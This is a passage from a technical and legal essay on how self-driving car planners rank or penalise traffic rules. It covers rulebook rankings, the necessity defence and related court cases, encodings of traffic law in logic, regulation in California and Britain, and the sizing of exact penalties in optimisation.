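This is a problem for strict rankings as well as for penalties, because hardly anybody would accept the first trajectory in that example. The blocked-lane example has the same problem. Of the trajectories that avoid a collision, the one that gets furthest never returns to its lane, and a strict ranking would choose it for that bit of extra progress. If the planner sorts progress into levels, that trajectory ties with the one that does return, and the lane rule decides between them.

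With levels, a ranking can also choose some compromises that no weighted sum of the raw costs can. Suppose three plans have costs [1, 10], [6, 6] and [10, 1]. The two extreme plans average [5.5, 5.5], which is lower than the middle plan on both rules, so at least one extreme has a lower total than the middle plan whatever the weights. A strict ranking also picks an extreme. But if costs of 1 and 6 on the first rule share a level and 10 falls in a worse one, the first two plans tie on that rule and the middle plan wins on the second.

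With levels, the planner may break an important rule more than it has to, because within a level it accepts a larger violation of the higher rule in return for a smaller violation of a lower one. In one of the tests by Halder and colleagues, the planner broke the second of eight rules further than necessary, which allowed it to keep the third. Levels don't remove the sensitivity to small differences either. If a boundary lay at 3.0055, the values 3.005 and 3.006 would fall into different levels, and the planner would again make the unreasonable choice. Setting the boundaries also means deciding how large a difference has to be before it counts, which is already a judgement about trade-offs.

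### Tests on abstract problems and simulated traffic

Halder and colleagues first measured how much the levels distort a ranking. They used an abstract problem with an exact solution, in which a point moves along a line for eight steps. Each step has a rule that requires the point to be below or above a threshold, and a point that obeys one rule may be unable to reach the next threshold in time. They generated 10,000 scenarios with random thresholds and increased the number of levels from 8 to 160. The unnecessary violation fell as they added levels and was already low with a limited number of them.

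They used the same 10,000 scenarios to test the solver, the program that searches for the best trajectory. It tries random steering and acceleration commands, keeps the promising ones and searches more narrowly around them in each round. The cost of its trajectories was on average 0.26 per cent above the true minimum, compared with 4.13 per cent for an older version of the solver. Because the search is random, it can't guarantee finding the best trajectory.

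The driving tests used 1,750 simulated scenes from CommonRoad, a public collection of traffic scenarios. The twelve rules included avoiding collisions, making way for ambulances, keeping a safe distance, staying in lane, giving way, obeying speed limits and keeping to a schedule. Each plan covered three seconds.

Halder and colleagues compared their method with the usual one, which finds the smallest possible violation of the most important rule, sets that as a constraint, minimises the violation of the next rule, and continues down the list.

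| | Single number | One rule at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes in which the method failed to find a solution | not reported | 51.3 per cent |
| Average time per plan | 0.38 s | 4.9 s |

Where both methods found a solution, the trajectories were almost equally good, so the single number is the more practical method with this solver. The failure rate is weaker evidence against handling one rule at a time in general, because a random search is poorly suited to it. With each new constraint, the solver discards every sample that doesn't match the earlier results, and it may eventually have none left. A solver designed for constraints might fail less often.

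At one busy junction, the simulated car moved aside for an ambulance, returned to its lane and set off to turn left. It then had to brake hard when an impatient driver cut in front of it. The planner drove sensibly here, but it isn't yet fast enough for every emergency. A car at 30 mph covers about five metres in 0.38 seconds. The tests ran on a powerful workstation, and Halder and colleagues haven't tried the planner on a real vehicle.

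They also didn't compare it with a planner that uses ordinary penalties, so the tests show that a computer can follow a ranking quickly but not whether a ranked planner drives better. Ordinary traffic may provide little evidence on that question, because how a planner compares violations makes no difference when the car can keep every rule. *Lexicographic Descent* (2024) compares two ways of optimising five ranked rules in 150 scenes recorded by Waymo. Both kept all five rules in most scenes, and they tied in 117.

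### Somebody still has to rank the rules

Supporters of rankings argue that it is easier to say which of two rules matters more than to say how much more. People who disagree about whether a collision is a thousand or a million times worse than crossing a line can still agree that the collision is worse. A ranked list is also easier for an official to read and object to than a table of weights.

The order of the rules can change which trajectory the car chooses. In the blocked-lane example, Halder and colleagues rank progress above lane keeping, and the car passes the vehicle. If an engineer swaps the two rules and repeats the binary construction, the trajectory that stays in its lane gets 5 and the one that passes and returns gets 9, so the car waits.

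Published rankings differ on this point. Among the twelve rules that Halder and colleagues use in their driving tests, lane keeping is sixth and the schedule is last. Another rule, about keeping traffic flowing, doesn't apply when a slow vehicle is ahead in the same lane. Under that ranking, a car behind the van would wait, the opposite of what the car does in their own example. Veer and colleagues rank the rules about solid and dashed lines above the rule about minimum speed. In one of their scenes, a car slow enough to stop behind a stationary vehicle does so. In a similar scene, the car is too fast to stop and the next lane is occupied, so it passes on the shoulder to avoid a collision.

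Xiao and colleagues ran into the problem themselves in one scene, where their ranking didn't express what they wanted. A pedestrian has just got out of a parked car ahead. Under the ranking, the best plan was to stop behind the car, because this broke only the minimum speed rule, the least important of the eight. They remarked that this might not be desirable, relaxed the lane rule by hand and obtained a trajectory that went slightly out of the lane and round the car.

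In a more troubling example, Censi and colleagues rank avoiding collisions for which the car would be at fault above avoiding collisions that somebody else causes. They tested this with two vehicles that suddenly appear 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, while the car is travelling at 9.5 metres per second. With the braking limit in the test, the car needs almost 13 metres to stop, so it can't avoid a collision. When the planner treated both kinds of collision alike, the car swerved into the other lane, where it had more room to slow down and would hit the other vehicle at a lower speed. When the planner ranked fault first, the car stayed in its lane, where it would hit a vehicle driving on the wrong side at a higher speed. A ranking can be easy to read and still be bad, as this one is, because it protects the operator from blame at the expense of the people in both vehicles.

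Censi and colleagues don't think engineers should make such choices alone. They want national or global regulations, developed after public debate, to set the priorities that concern safety and liability, and would leave the rest to manufacturers. They put human safety at the top but consider the order of the other groups open for discussion.

The number of rules is another difficulty. NuTonomy's software had about 15 rules in 2019, but Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. Two hundred rules make 19,900 pairs. They proposed sorting the rules into about a dozen ranked groups, which is far more manageable than comparing every pair. However, the planner still needs another way to compare violations within a group. Reyes Castro and colleagues used weights for this, so someone still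 has to decide how large each weight should be, though on a smaller scale.

Leaving some rules unranked makes agreement even easier, but it can leave the planner with several plans and no best one, as with the two ways round the obstacle. Censi and colleagues allow this deliberately, because a regulator doesn't need to decide how every car passes every obstacle. They expect each developer to complete the ranking. Two cars that follow the same public rulebook could then behave differently in the same scene, so the regulator has to make sure it leaves open only choices that can safely vary.

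### A little of one thing for a lot of another

The most serious objection to ranking rules is that it ignores how badly each rule is broken. If the red-light rule ranks above the speed limit, the car won't run a red light to avoid speeding slightly on a few streets. But it would also drive at 85 mph through a whole town to avoid creeping across one empty junction on red, even though breaking the lower-ranked rule that badly can be more dangerous.

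Xiao and colleagues also used their ranking to judge hand-drawn trajectories, scoring each violation from 0 to 1. One trajectory scored 0.01 for passing a moving vehicle slightly too closely and 0.025 for leaving its lane. It failed the test because the planner found an alternative that kept the full distance. The alternative gained a tiny amount of clearance but lost a lot of speed, scoring 0.028 for leaving the lane and 0.742 for breaking the minimum speed rule. They acknowledge that their test can fail a trajectory over a slight difference and suggest an intermediate grade, such as a provisional pass, for borderline cases.

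The same difficulty arises with waiting time on a blocked road. If progress ranks above lane keeping, the car has to pass the van at once, even if the tow truck is due in a minute. It also has to overtake a queue of cars at a red light whenever the oncoming lane is clear. If lane keeping ranks above progress, the car waits for as long as the van is there. Most people would want it to wait for a while and then pass, which is what it would do if the penalty for delay grew over time.

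An engineer can get a similar result from a ranking by splitting a rule in two. A rule against blocking the road for more than five minutes could rank above lane keeping, and a general preference for progress could rank below lane keeping. The car would then wait five minutes before crossing the line to pass. A rule against exceeding the limit by 20 mph could likewise rank above the red-light rule, and a rule against any speeding could rank below it. This works well when there is a natural threshold, but choosing five minutes rather than two is a judgement about how much delay justifies crossing the line.

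A threshold is hardest to avoid for the top-ranked rule. No trajectory has a collision risk of exactly zero, because another driver can always do something unexpected. A planner that put minimising that risk before everything else would choose the tiniest reduction in risk over any amount of progress, and would probably stay parked. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* and *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) begin to extend rulebooks to uncertain outcomes. The planner by Halder and colleagues avoids the problem by predicting that every other vehicle will keep its current velocity, and then treating a collision as either happening or not. With a more realistic prediction, someone would have to decide how small a risk the planner may treat as zero.

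## The case for following the law, including its exceptions

Engineers who rank traffic rules or attach penalties to them have to decide when a car may break a rule. D'Amato and colleagues argue that lawmakers and courts have already made most of these decisions. The traffic code is only one part of the law, and other parts, such as the necessity defence and appeal court rulings, determine when a driver may break it. On this view, a car that follows the whole law needs no general permission to weigh violations against other goals, such as a shorter trip.

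One co-author, the Stanford engineer Chris Gerdes, had earlier favoured something closer to penalties. In 2016, he and Thornton suggested treating traffic laws as costs and collision avoidance as a constraint. By 2023, when he was interviewed for Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars*, he thought a car should break the law only when it has to in order to avoid a collision. He also said that a car has no legal basis for speeding just because the drivers around it do, although he and Thornton had cited speeding, among other habits, in favour of treating laws as costs.

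Gerdes wrote the 2022 article with collaborators at Ford, which has a policy of always following the law. The project began with the question of whether that policy covers automated driving. This may explain why the group looked for answers in the law, but the group's arguments don't depend on Ford's policy.

### More law than the traffic code

American states base their traffic codes on a model law, the Uniform Vehicle Code. Some of its rules contain exceptions. For instance, it generally forbids stopping in a junction but allows it when a driver has to stop to avoid other traffic. Other rules are deliberately vague, such as those requiring drivers to stay in their lane "as nearly as practicable" and follow at a "reasonable and prudent" distance.

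Courts fill in some of the detail. Under California's civil jury instructions, ordinary care can include swerving as well as braking. Florida courts presume that a driver who runs into the car in front was negligent, but in *Tozier v. Jarvis* (1985) the judges listed three circumstances that rebut the presumption: the rear car had a mechanical failure, the front car stopped unexpectedly or suddenly changed lanes, or the front car had stopped illegally. Other rulings are strict, such as another Florida court's holding that stopping more than 12 inches from the kerb gave the police sufficient grounds for a traffic stop.

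An engineer can't rely on finding a ruling for every situation, because few traffic cases reach an appeals court and each ruling applies only in its own state.

D'Amato and colleagues want the car to comply where the law contains no exception or defence, partly because this keeps people in control of it. If a city lowers a speed limit, every compliant car slows down at once, whereas human drivers may ignore the new sign. A developer who thinks a rule reduces mobility without improving safety should raise it with regulators, so that the public has a say and programmers don't choose which laws their cars follow.

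This is a good argument against penalties that a company sets in private, but a weaker one against penalties that a regulator sets and publishes, since the public could debate those numbers as it debates a speed limit.

### The six conditions of necessity

A driver who pleads necessity admits the offence but argues that there was no reasonable alternative, and a judge or jury decides whether the defence succeeds. A driver covered by an exception has committed no offence. Texas and some other states have written the necessity defence into their criminal codes, while elsewhere it rests on court decisions.

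D'Amato and colleagues quote Florida's standard jury instructions, which set six conditions:

1. The defendant reasonably believed that a danger or emergency existed, and had not intentionally caused it.
2. It threatened significant harm to the defendant or somebody else.
3. The harm was real, imminent and impending.
4. The defendant had no reasonable way to avoid it except by committing the offence.
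5. The defendant committed the offence out of necessity, to avoid the danger.
6. The harm avoided outweighs the harm caused.

The first condition requires a reasonable belief, so an understandable mistake does not necessarily rule out the defence. The condition also excludes people who created the danger on purpose. D'Amato and colleagues add that a car should still avoid hurting somebody even if it caused the emergency itself. The defence might then fail in court, but the car should not stay in its lane and hit a pedestrian for that reason.

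The third and fourth conditions exclude most everyday reasons for breaking a rule, because the harm is too remote or the driver could have waited. The fifth limits how long a violation can last, so necessity no longer excuses a driver who stays in the oncoming lane after the danger has passed.

A car easily meets the sixth condition if it avoids a collision by crossing a line into an empty lane. But D'Amato and colleagues warn that a court could consider the manoeuvre negligent rather than necessary if the car can't see whether the lane is empty.

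The table applies the conditions to three cases.

| Condition | Crossing a line to avoid a cyclist | Crossing a line to pass a double-parked vehicle | Speeding to hospital with an injured passenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Danger, not intentionally caused | Met | Not met, since nobody is in danger | Met |
| 2. Significant harm | Met | Not met | Met if the injury is serious |
| 3. Imminent harm | Met | Not met | Depends on how quickly the passenger needs treatment |
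| 4. No reasonable alternative | Met if braking in the lane can't prevent the collision | Not met, since the car can wait | Doubtful if an ambulance can come in time |
| 5. Done to avoid the danger | Met until the cyclist is safe | Not met | Met on the way to the hospital |
| 6. Greater harm avoided | Met if the other lane is clear | Not met | Depends on the speed and the traffic |

The cyclist is the clearest case. The double-parked vehicle fails the test from the start, so a car can legally pass it only if the traffic code makes an exception. Florida has one for obstructions, but California's section on double yellow lines does not. The same software could therefore pass the vehicle in Miami and wait behind it in Los Angeles, and it would treat the broken-down van the same way.

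The trip to hospital is the hardest case, because four of the six answers depend on facts that people could dispute afterwards.

### What the courts decided

To show that the law supports drivers in emergencies, D'Amato and colleagues quote a judge's remark that nobody should have to "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code". The remark comes from *People v. Morris* (1987), in which the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of California upheld Ronald Morris's conviction for reckless driving on his motorcycle. Morris had received a message about a medical emergency at his home and testified that he believed his girlfriend was having a miscarriage.

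The trial judge had let the jury consider necessity, and the jury still convicted him. The appeal judges ruled that the jury shouldn't have been allowed to consider it. His girlfriend was not on the motorcycle, and he could have telephoned for help. An ambulance would also have had lights and a siren to warn other people on the road.

The famous remark is an aside about a different situation, in which the driver or a passenger has the medical emergency. The judges thought such a driver should be allowed to argue necessity, but they didn't say the argument would succeed.

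*Morris* therefore gives only modest support to a car that speeds to hospital with a bleeding passenger, and it counts against an empty car that speeds to pick one up. The option of phoning for help is also a greater problem for a driverless taxi than it was for Morris, because any remote staff in contact with the taxi can call an ambulance while it is still moving.

The Texas case that D'Amato and colleagues cite is also less direct than it seems. A police officer followed and stopped a Jeep that was drifting from side to side at 13 mph below the speed limit. The driver, James Leming, pleaded guilty to driving while intoxicated and was convicted, but he argued that the officer had no grounds to stop him. In *Leming v. State* (2016), the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals upheld the stop.

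Under the lead opinion's reading of the duty to stay in one lane "as nearly as practical", a driver commits no offence by prudently leaving the lane to avoid a fallen branch or a stray cyclist. This is useful to an engineer, but it concerns the meaning of the lane rule, not the defence of necessity. Only four of the nine judges joined that part of the opinion, so it didn't bind lower courts.

The same court settled the matter in November 2022 in *State v. Hardin* (2022), a case about a driver whose rear tyre had briefly touched the line between two lanes. According to a summary by TDCAA (2022), an association of Texas prosecutors, the court held that leaving a lane is an offence under that section only if the driver does so unsafely. The lead opinion in *Leming* had treated leaving a lane as an offence even when it endangered nobody.

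A safe swerve around a cyclist is still lawful under this section, but for a different reason. Developers who had programmed the earlier reading would have ended up with a stricter rule than the law required. Following the law therefore includes keeping up with changes in how courts read it.

### Four principles in order of priority

D'Amato and colleagues turn their reading of the law into four principles, numbered 0, 1, 2A and 2B.

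- **Principle 0.** The car keeps a strict duty of care to each road user. It may not breach its duty to one person to resolve a conflict with another.
- **Principle 1.** The car may set aside a provision of the traffic code to avoid or lessen an imminent collision, if no lawful manoeuvre would avoid it, the car predicts greater harm from following the code, and the manoeuvre breaches no duty to anybody else.
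- **Principle 2A.** Otherwise, the car follows every explicit rule.
- **Principle 2B.** Where a rule calls for judgement, the car chooses manoeuvres that help it or others to get where they are going, provided that the risk is not unreasonable.

Under Principle 1, a car may exceed the speed limit to get out of another vehicle's way if braking wouldn't help, but under Principle 2A it may not do so just to finish a lane change. Principle 2B covers the double-parked vehicle in a state where drivers may cross the line to avoid an obstruction. The law there doesn't list every kind of obstruction, so the car may treat the parked vehicle as one and pass when it is reasonably safe.

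This is a ranking, like those in rulebooks, and it takes its order from the law. Unlike most of those rankings, the one from D'Amato and colleagues counts any collision as harm, whatever its severity, so the car doesn't have to estimate who would be hurt and how badly.

D'Amato and colleagues have practical and moral reasons for wanting cars to follow the law. No car can reliably predict the outcome of a collision several seconds ahead. The philosopher Patrick Lin has pointed out that a car designed to minimise injuries might aim for a cyclist with a helmet rather than one without, because the first is more likely to survive. That would punish people for protecting themselves. D'Amato and colleagues also think that people who follow the rules have a right not to be drawn into somebody else's collision, even if involving them would reduce the total harm.

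### Three distances around the car

A planner needs these principles in a form it can calculate, so D'Amato and colleagues define three boundaries around the car, which they call envelopes.

- The outermost is the ride comfort envelope. If another road user comes inside it, the car may have to brake or steer uncomfortably.
- The duty of care envelope is the smallest acceptable distance to another road user. It can depend on speed, the road surface, the weather and whether the other road user is a vehicle or a pedestrian.
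- The collision envelope is at or just beyond the surface of the car, with a margin for errors in the sensors.

In ordinary driving, the planner keeps everybody outside the first two envelopes and follows the code, giving up comfort if it has to. When somebody enters the duty of care envelope but the planner predicts no collision, as when another car cuts in, it must restore the distance within a reasonable time. It must still follow the code while doing this, so it can't cross a solid line.

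If the planner predicts that somebody will enter the collision envelope, it looks for a trajectory in this order:

1. avoid the collision, keep the required distance from everybody and follow the code;
2. avoid the collision and follow the code, but give up the required distance from the person or object that caused the danger;
3. avoid the collision and break the code, without coming too close to anybody else;
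4. if no trajectory avoids the collision under these conditions, brake and steer as hard as possible to reduce its force, still without coming too close to anybody else.

In the third step, the trajectory must end with the car either following the code again or in a safe state, such as a controlled stop. A planner typically looks about ten seconds ahead, so without this condition it could choose a trajectory that avoids one collision but leads to another just after that.

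D'Amato and colleagues illustrate the method with a pedestrian who suddenly steps onto a two-lane road with a double yellow line. If the oncoming lane is empty, the self-driving car crosses the line and returns. If another car is coming, the self-driving car stays in its lane and brakes as hard as it can, even though it will hit the pedestrian.

The rule forbids the car from bringing the oncoming vehicle inside the duty of care envelope at all, which is harder to defend than forbidding a swerve into a head-on collision. Suppose the envelope requires one metre of clearance, and the car could miss the pedestrian by passing 60 centimetres from the other vehicle. Nobody would be hit, but the planner has to reject the trajectory. A planner that used penalties would weigh the missing 40 centimetres of clearance against hitting the pedestrian, and would swerve.

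D'Amato and colleagues recognise part of this problem, warning that too large an envelope can rule out manoeuvres that would have prevented a collision. For this reason, they consider the following distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of safety rules from the company Mobileye, larger than the legal duty of care requires. A smaller envelope makes such cases rarer, but some trajectory will always miss the required distance by a few centimetres.

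The third step leaves another gap because the principles don't determine which of two violations is less serious. If a car can avoid the pedestrian either by crossing the line or by driving through a red light, and neither endangers anybody, the principles permit both, so the planner still needs a ranking or penalties to choose between them. D'Amato and colleagues also report no simulation or road test of their method.

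### Writing legal exceptions in logic

A car can use the law's exceptions only if someone writes them in a form a computer can apply. *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law* (Prakken, 2017) examines how hard this would be for Dutch law. It covers exceptions, conflicts between rules, vague terms and changes in the rules, all of which researchers have long considered difficult for computer models of law.

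D'Amato and colleagues recount that Prakken found that conflicts between rules need explicit priorities. Questions of liability are harder because they depend on what is reasonable, and he suggested that industry standards could define this more precisely for automated vehicles. He also doubted that engineers need a separate ethics for dilemmas. Traffic law already reflects the values of safety and efficiency, so it requires almost the same things as ethics. Where the traffic code seems to conflict with ethics, other law often resolves the conflict. Dutch courts, for example, have accepted running a red light to take an injured person to hospital.

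Researchers have since encoded parts of several traffic codes. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (Collenette, Dennis and Fisher, 2022) describes earlier work by Bhuiyan on the overtaking rules of Queensland, Australia. Bhuiyan used a logic that allows for exceptions, like the defeasible rules in AOPL-P, and tested it on simulated overtaking manoeuvres that experts interpreted.

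*Mind the Gaps* (Sartor, Wyner and Contissa, 2025) encodes rules about junctions from the British Highway Code in Logical English, a restricted form of English that a program translates into the programming language Prolog. A lawyer can read the same text that the car's software uses. The Highway Code's wording makes the translation easier, because it uses "must" for legal duties and words such as "should" for advice.

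Their system distinguishes three kinds of violation. A monitor, such as a roadside camera, records a potential violation when a vehicle moves through a red light. A second program, the validator, then checks whether the rules gave the vehicle permission:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathit{punishable}(v, a) &\leftarrow \mathit{potential}(v, a),\ \text{not}\ \mathit{permitted}(v, a)\\
\mathit{mitigated}(v, a) &\leftarrow \mathit{potential}(v, a),\ \mathit{permitted}(v, a)
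\end{aligned}
$$

Here $v$ is the vehicle and $a$ is the action. In a simulation with three roads and two junctions, entering on red was a punishable violation for an ordinary car but only a mitigated one for an ambulance, because the rules let an ambulance enter on red if it doesn't have to give way to another vehicle.

The ambulance had permission all along, so what Sartor and colleagues call a mitigated violation is in this case an exception. The code therefore handles exceptions that have been written into it, but it can't yet recognise a new reason that a court might accept as necessity. Sartor and colleagues mention a driver caught speeding who cites a medical emergency, but nothing in the published rules would excuse that driver.

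To allow for such reasons, Sartor and Wyner suggest including a general term for abnormal situations in the rules, since they accept that nobody can list every one. Either a listed exception or a justification that the car supplies at the time can satisfy that term.

The car loses points for each violation the validator confirms, and the fewer points it has left, the less likely it is to break another rule. This brings back a kind of penalty, but only after a judgement that the car actually broke a rule. The car might also speed because the vehicles around it are speeding. Programming it to accept that justification doesn't make the justification legally valid, and Gerdes says it has no legal basis.

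### Urgent trips and blocked roads

The legal approach works well when a collision is imminent, apart from the problem with clearance. The car's sensors can detect the danger, the violation lasts a few seconds, and courts are familiar with the defence. A high enough penalty for collisions would usually produce the same manoeuvre.

The two approaches differ more on an urgent trip. If a passenger is bleeding but the road ahead is clear, there is no threat of a collision, so Principle 1 doesn't apply and the car must follow every explicit rule. The planner by Tummala and Inclezan could instead take a deadline for reaching the hospital and find the lowest-penalty plan that meets it.

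D'Amato and colleagues are stricter here than the law they rely on. Florida's conditions refer to significant harm, not only collisions. Under the aside in *Morris*, a driver with an injured passenger could argue necessity, and the Dutch cases go further. A car built on the four principles would therefore obey the law in a situation where a court might acquit a human driver for breaking it.

In a city where an ambulance arrives within minutes, calling one will usually be better than speeding to the hospital, because the crew can start treatment on the way and other drivers can hear the ambulance coming. The argument is much weaker on a remote road where the nearest ambulance is an hour away.

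Lawmakers could also write an exception for medical trips, for example by letting a car go through a red light after it has stopped and checked that the junction is clear. The manoeuvre would then be lawful, so the car wouldn't need permission to break the law. This would preserve the public control that D'Amato and colleagues value, but it wouldn't help a passenger who needs a hospital before lawmakers pass the exception.

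The broken-down van raises the same problem in a state without an exception for obstructions. The car waits behind the van, and D'Amato and colleagues concede that strict compliance may reduce mobility. Many human drivers would cross the line after a few minutes. Some would be fined, but most would face no consequences, so lawmakers have had little pressure to add an exception. Large numbers of cars that don't cross might create that pressure, but they would also delay everybody behind them.

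### Can a company plead necessity in advance?

Necessity developed as a defence for people who had to decide in an emergency, but an engineer who programs a car to cross a solid line decides months or years earlier. D'Amato and colleagues conclude that a developer may legally program the car to break the traffic code when a collision is imminent. However, the cases they rely on concern human drivers and so don't settle whether a company could use the defence.

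Several conditions are hard to apply to a company. The first requires a reasonable belief that there is danger, and it isn't clear whether that belief would be the engineer's general expectation or the car's calculation at the time. The engineer also had alternatives that a driver in an emergency lacks, such as making the car approach parked vehicles more slowly.

A line of California cases could also make it harder to defend programmed violations as necessary. *How have courts interpreted the defense of necessity*, a page from the legal research company Alexi, quotes *People v. Miceli* (2002). The court rejected the defense where it would encourage people to break the law, particularly to prevent a "future, necessarily speculative threat to life". That reasoning could apply to self-driving cars because every emergency a car might face is still in the future when the engineer writes its program.

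The best reply is that the engineer breaks no law by writing the program. Its instruction to cross the line applies only if a collision is about to happen. A driving instructor who teaches pupils to swerve around a child does much the same, and nobody would accuse the instructor of planning a traffic offence.

This reply is convincing for a narrow instruction that closely follows the conditions of the defence, but less so for a penalty table that lets the car cross a line whenever this saves enough time. A car using such a table would break the law in situations that its designers knew no court would consider an emergency. The table could then become evidence that the company had planned the violations.

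A blog post by the Michigan law review MTTLR suggests that developers may have to program cars to break the law so that the cars behave predictably among human drivers, but that manufacturers could then be civilly liable for the resulting harm. Even if a company were acquitted of a traffic charge, an injured person could still argue that it hadn't designed a reasonably safe car.

### Who answers for a driverless car's violation

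When there is no human driver to charge, responsibility shifts towards the company. Sartor and colleagues argue that manufacturers and programmers bear most of the liability for highly automated cars, and that the law should expect these cars to be at least as safe as a careful human driver. Prakken (2016) argued that if a human remains legally responsible for a machine, that person must ensure that the machine's behaviour does not put them in breach of the law.

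Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1777* (2024), police officers have been able since 1 July 2026 to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when they see a driverless car apparently break a traffic law. The notice records the alleged violation, the time and place, and the number plate. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) describes the next steps in its *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026). The officer gives the notice to the manufacturer, often by leaving it in the car with the registration papers. The manufacturer must forward it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marked the driving as a danger to others. A manufacturer that misses the deadline can lose its permit.

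The notice itself carries no fine. The trade magazine Land Line reported criticism that the bill doesn't specify what happens to a company that gets one. The DMV has since said, in a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2026), that it investigates, decides what the company must fix, and may restrict, suspend or revoke the permit if the company can't fix it. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, the agency can also limit a company's fleet size and where, how fast and in what weather its vehicles drive.

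This system is better suited to patterns than to single violations. According to the Office of Assemblymember Phil Ting's *Public Safety To Improve When Autonomous Vehicles Operate On CA Streets* (2024), the notices are meant to inform the DMV about repeated problems. A company is unlikely to lose its permit because a car swerved once around a cyclist, but it might if its cars crossed lane lines hundreds of times to pass delivery vans.

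A notice also doesn't create a presumption that the car is unsafe. The company may contest "the nature or occurrence" of the violation, so it can argue that an exception applied. The bill doesn't mention necessity or any other justification, so the DMV decides how much weight to give a good reason.

Companies could explain their reasons earlier. The California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires permit applicants to describe a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe to operate. A company could use the safety case to state when its cars will cross a solid line, and the DMV could object before anybody is at risk.

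The California Legislature has given officials more direct control at emergency scenes. They must be able to reach a remote operator within 30 seconds, and that operator must be able to stop or move the car as they direct. If officials send an electronic message to clear an area, the company has two minutes to instruct its fleet to leave or avoid it. At a fire, the car therefore doesn't have to weigh road markings against the firefighters' needs, because an official can decide.

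In Britain, the Highway Code has stated since 2022 that people aren't responsible for how a self-driving vehicle drives while it is properly driving itself, as Sartor and colleagues note. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 expands this into a full system in which a company, the authorised self-driving entity, is responsible for the vehicle's behaviour. Regulators can fine the company or withdraw its authorisation. The government says it aims to have the whole system in force in the second half of 2027.

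The Act requires an authorised vehicle to travel safely and legally, but it defines "legally" as having an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. The government must also publish safety principles that aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A careful driver may edge past a red light to let an ambulance through, which is still an infraction. The Act doesn't excuse that manoeuvre, but a vehicle that occasionally did the same could still meet the standard for authorisation.

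The expert group that advised the European Commission on the ethics of automated vehicles was more open to deliberate violations. In 2020, it described traffic rules as a means to road safety rather than an end in themselves. It recommended that researchers and policymakers work out when lawmakers should change a rule, when a car may break one, and when the car should leave that decision to a human. The recommendations aren't binding, so a company that wants its cars to break a rule for safety still needs an exception or a defence in the law of the country where the cars drive.

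## How large each penalty should be

When a car must break one of two traffic rules and the law doesn't settle which, a planner that uses penalties breaks the one with the lower penalty. Engineers choose the penalties with certain situations in mind. The main disagreement about penalties is whether those that work in these situations will also work in ones the engineers didn't foresee.

### The smallest penalty that keeps a rule

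A slack variable lets a planner penalize every metre the car goes over a line. A simple example shows how large the penalty must be.

A car is passing a parked van on a road with a solid centre line. It can squeeze past inside its lane, but the ride would be most comfortable a metre over the line. Let $x$ be the car's distance over the line in metres, and let the discomfort be $(x-1)^2$. With a charge of $w$ per metre, the total cost is

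$$J(x) = (x-1)^2 + w\,s, \qquad s = \max(0, x)$$

For a car on the line, moving left lowers the discomfort by 2 per metre, which is the steepness of $(x-1)^2$ at $x = 0$. It also raises the penalty by $w$ per metre. If $w$ is 2 or more, moving left never lowers the total of discomfort and penalty, so the car stays at $x = 0$. If $w$ is less than 2, the total is lowest at $x = 1 - w/2$. With a $w$ of 1, the car drives half a metre over the line just for comfort.

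Now suppose the van sticks out further, and the car is too close to stop and must cross at least half a metre into the other lane. With any $w$ of 2 or more, it crosses by exactly half a metre. With a large enough linear penalty, the car therefore obeys the rule whenever it can and otherwise breaks it as little as possible. Mathematicians call such a penalty exact. The threshold, 2 here, is the rule's Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the car's other costs would fall if the rule were relaxed slightly.

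With a squared penalty, $w s^2$, the minimum is at $x = 1/(1+w)$, so the car always crosses the line a little. A weight of 9 leaves it 10 centimetres over, and a weight of 99 leaves it one centimetre over. Engineers still like squared penalties because a linear penalty has a sharp corner at the limit, which some solvers handle badly. *Learning Model Predictive Control for Competitive Autonomous Racing* (2020) prefers the smoother of two formulas for that reason. *Embedded Online Optimization for Model Predictive Control at Megahertz Rates* (2013) adds linear and squared terms together, which is still exact if the linear weight is large enough.

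With a fixed penalty, like most of those in Tummala and Inclezan's Traffic Norms, the car compares the total gain from breaking a rule with the whole penalty. In the first scene, staying on the line has a discomfort of 1 and moving a metre over has none, so a fixed penalty above 1 keeps the car in its lane. But if the car has to cross by half a metre, it incurs the same penalty as it would for a full metre, so it crosses by the full metre to avoid the discomfort.

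The threshold also changes with the scene. If the van's door is open and the discomfort doubles to $2(x-1)^2$, the threshold rises to 4. A weight of 3, which kept the car in its lane before, now lets it drift 25 centimetres over the line. *Friction-Adaptive Stochastic Nonlinear Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) advises choosing a weight large enough that the slack is zero whenever a feasible solution exists. To guarantee that, an engineer would have to know the highest threshold in any scene the car might meet.

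The theorem behind exact penalties assumes a convex problem, which roughly means that a solver can't get stuck on a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Passing a broken-down van isn't a convex problem, because the car gains nothing by going 10 centimetres over the line but can continue its trip by going two metres over. If getting past is worth 60 points and the penalty is $w$ points per metre, the car crosses whenever $w$ is below 30, although the slope at the line suggests that a tiny weight would be enough to stop it. If the value of getting past grows with every minute of waiting, any finite weight eventually becomes too small, so a rule that protects pedestrians still needs a hard constraint.

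### Why not make every penalty enormous?

Rounding is the first problem with choosing a huge weight to be sure of exceeding an unknown threshold. A standard 64-bit floating-point number holds about 16 significant digits, so if a violation adds $10^{17}$ to the total penalty of each of two trajectories, a difference of 1 in their comfort terms is lost. The ranking that Halder and colleagues pack into a single number already uses 52 of the 53 available bits.

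Very unequal weights also slow down the solver. A simple solver adjusts the trajectory in steps, which must be short enough not to overshoot in the direction where the total penalty curves most sharply. If the penalty for being on the wrong side of the line curves a million times more sharply than the penalty for driving at the wrong speed, the solver may need around a million steps to find the right speed. More sophisticated solvers rescale the problem to even out the curvature, but rounding errors still grow with the ratio between the two. A planner that has a fraction of a second per cycle may have to return a trajectory it hasn't finished improving.

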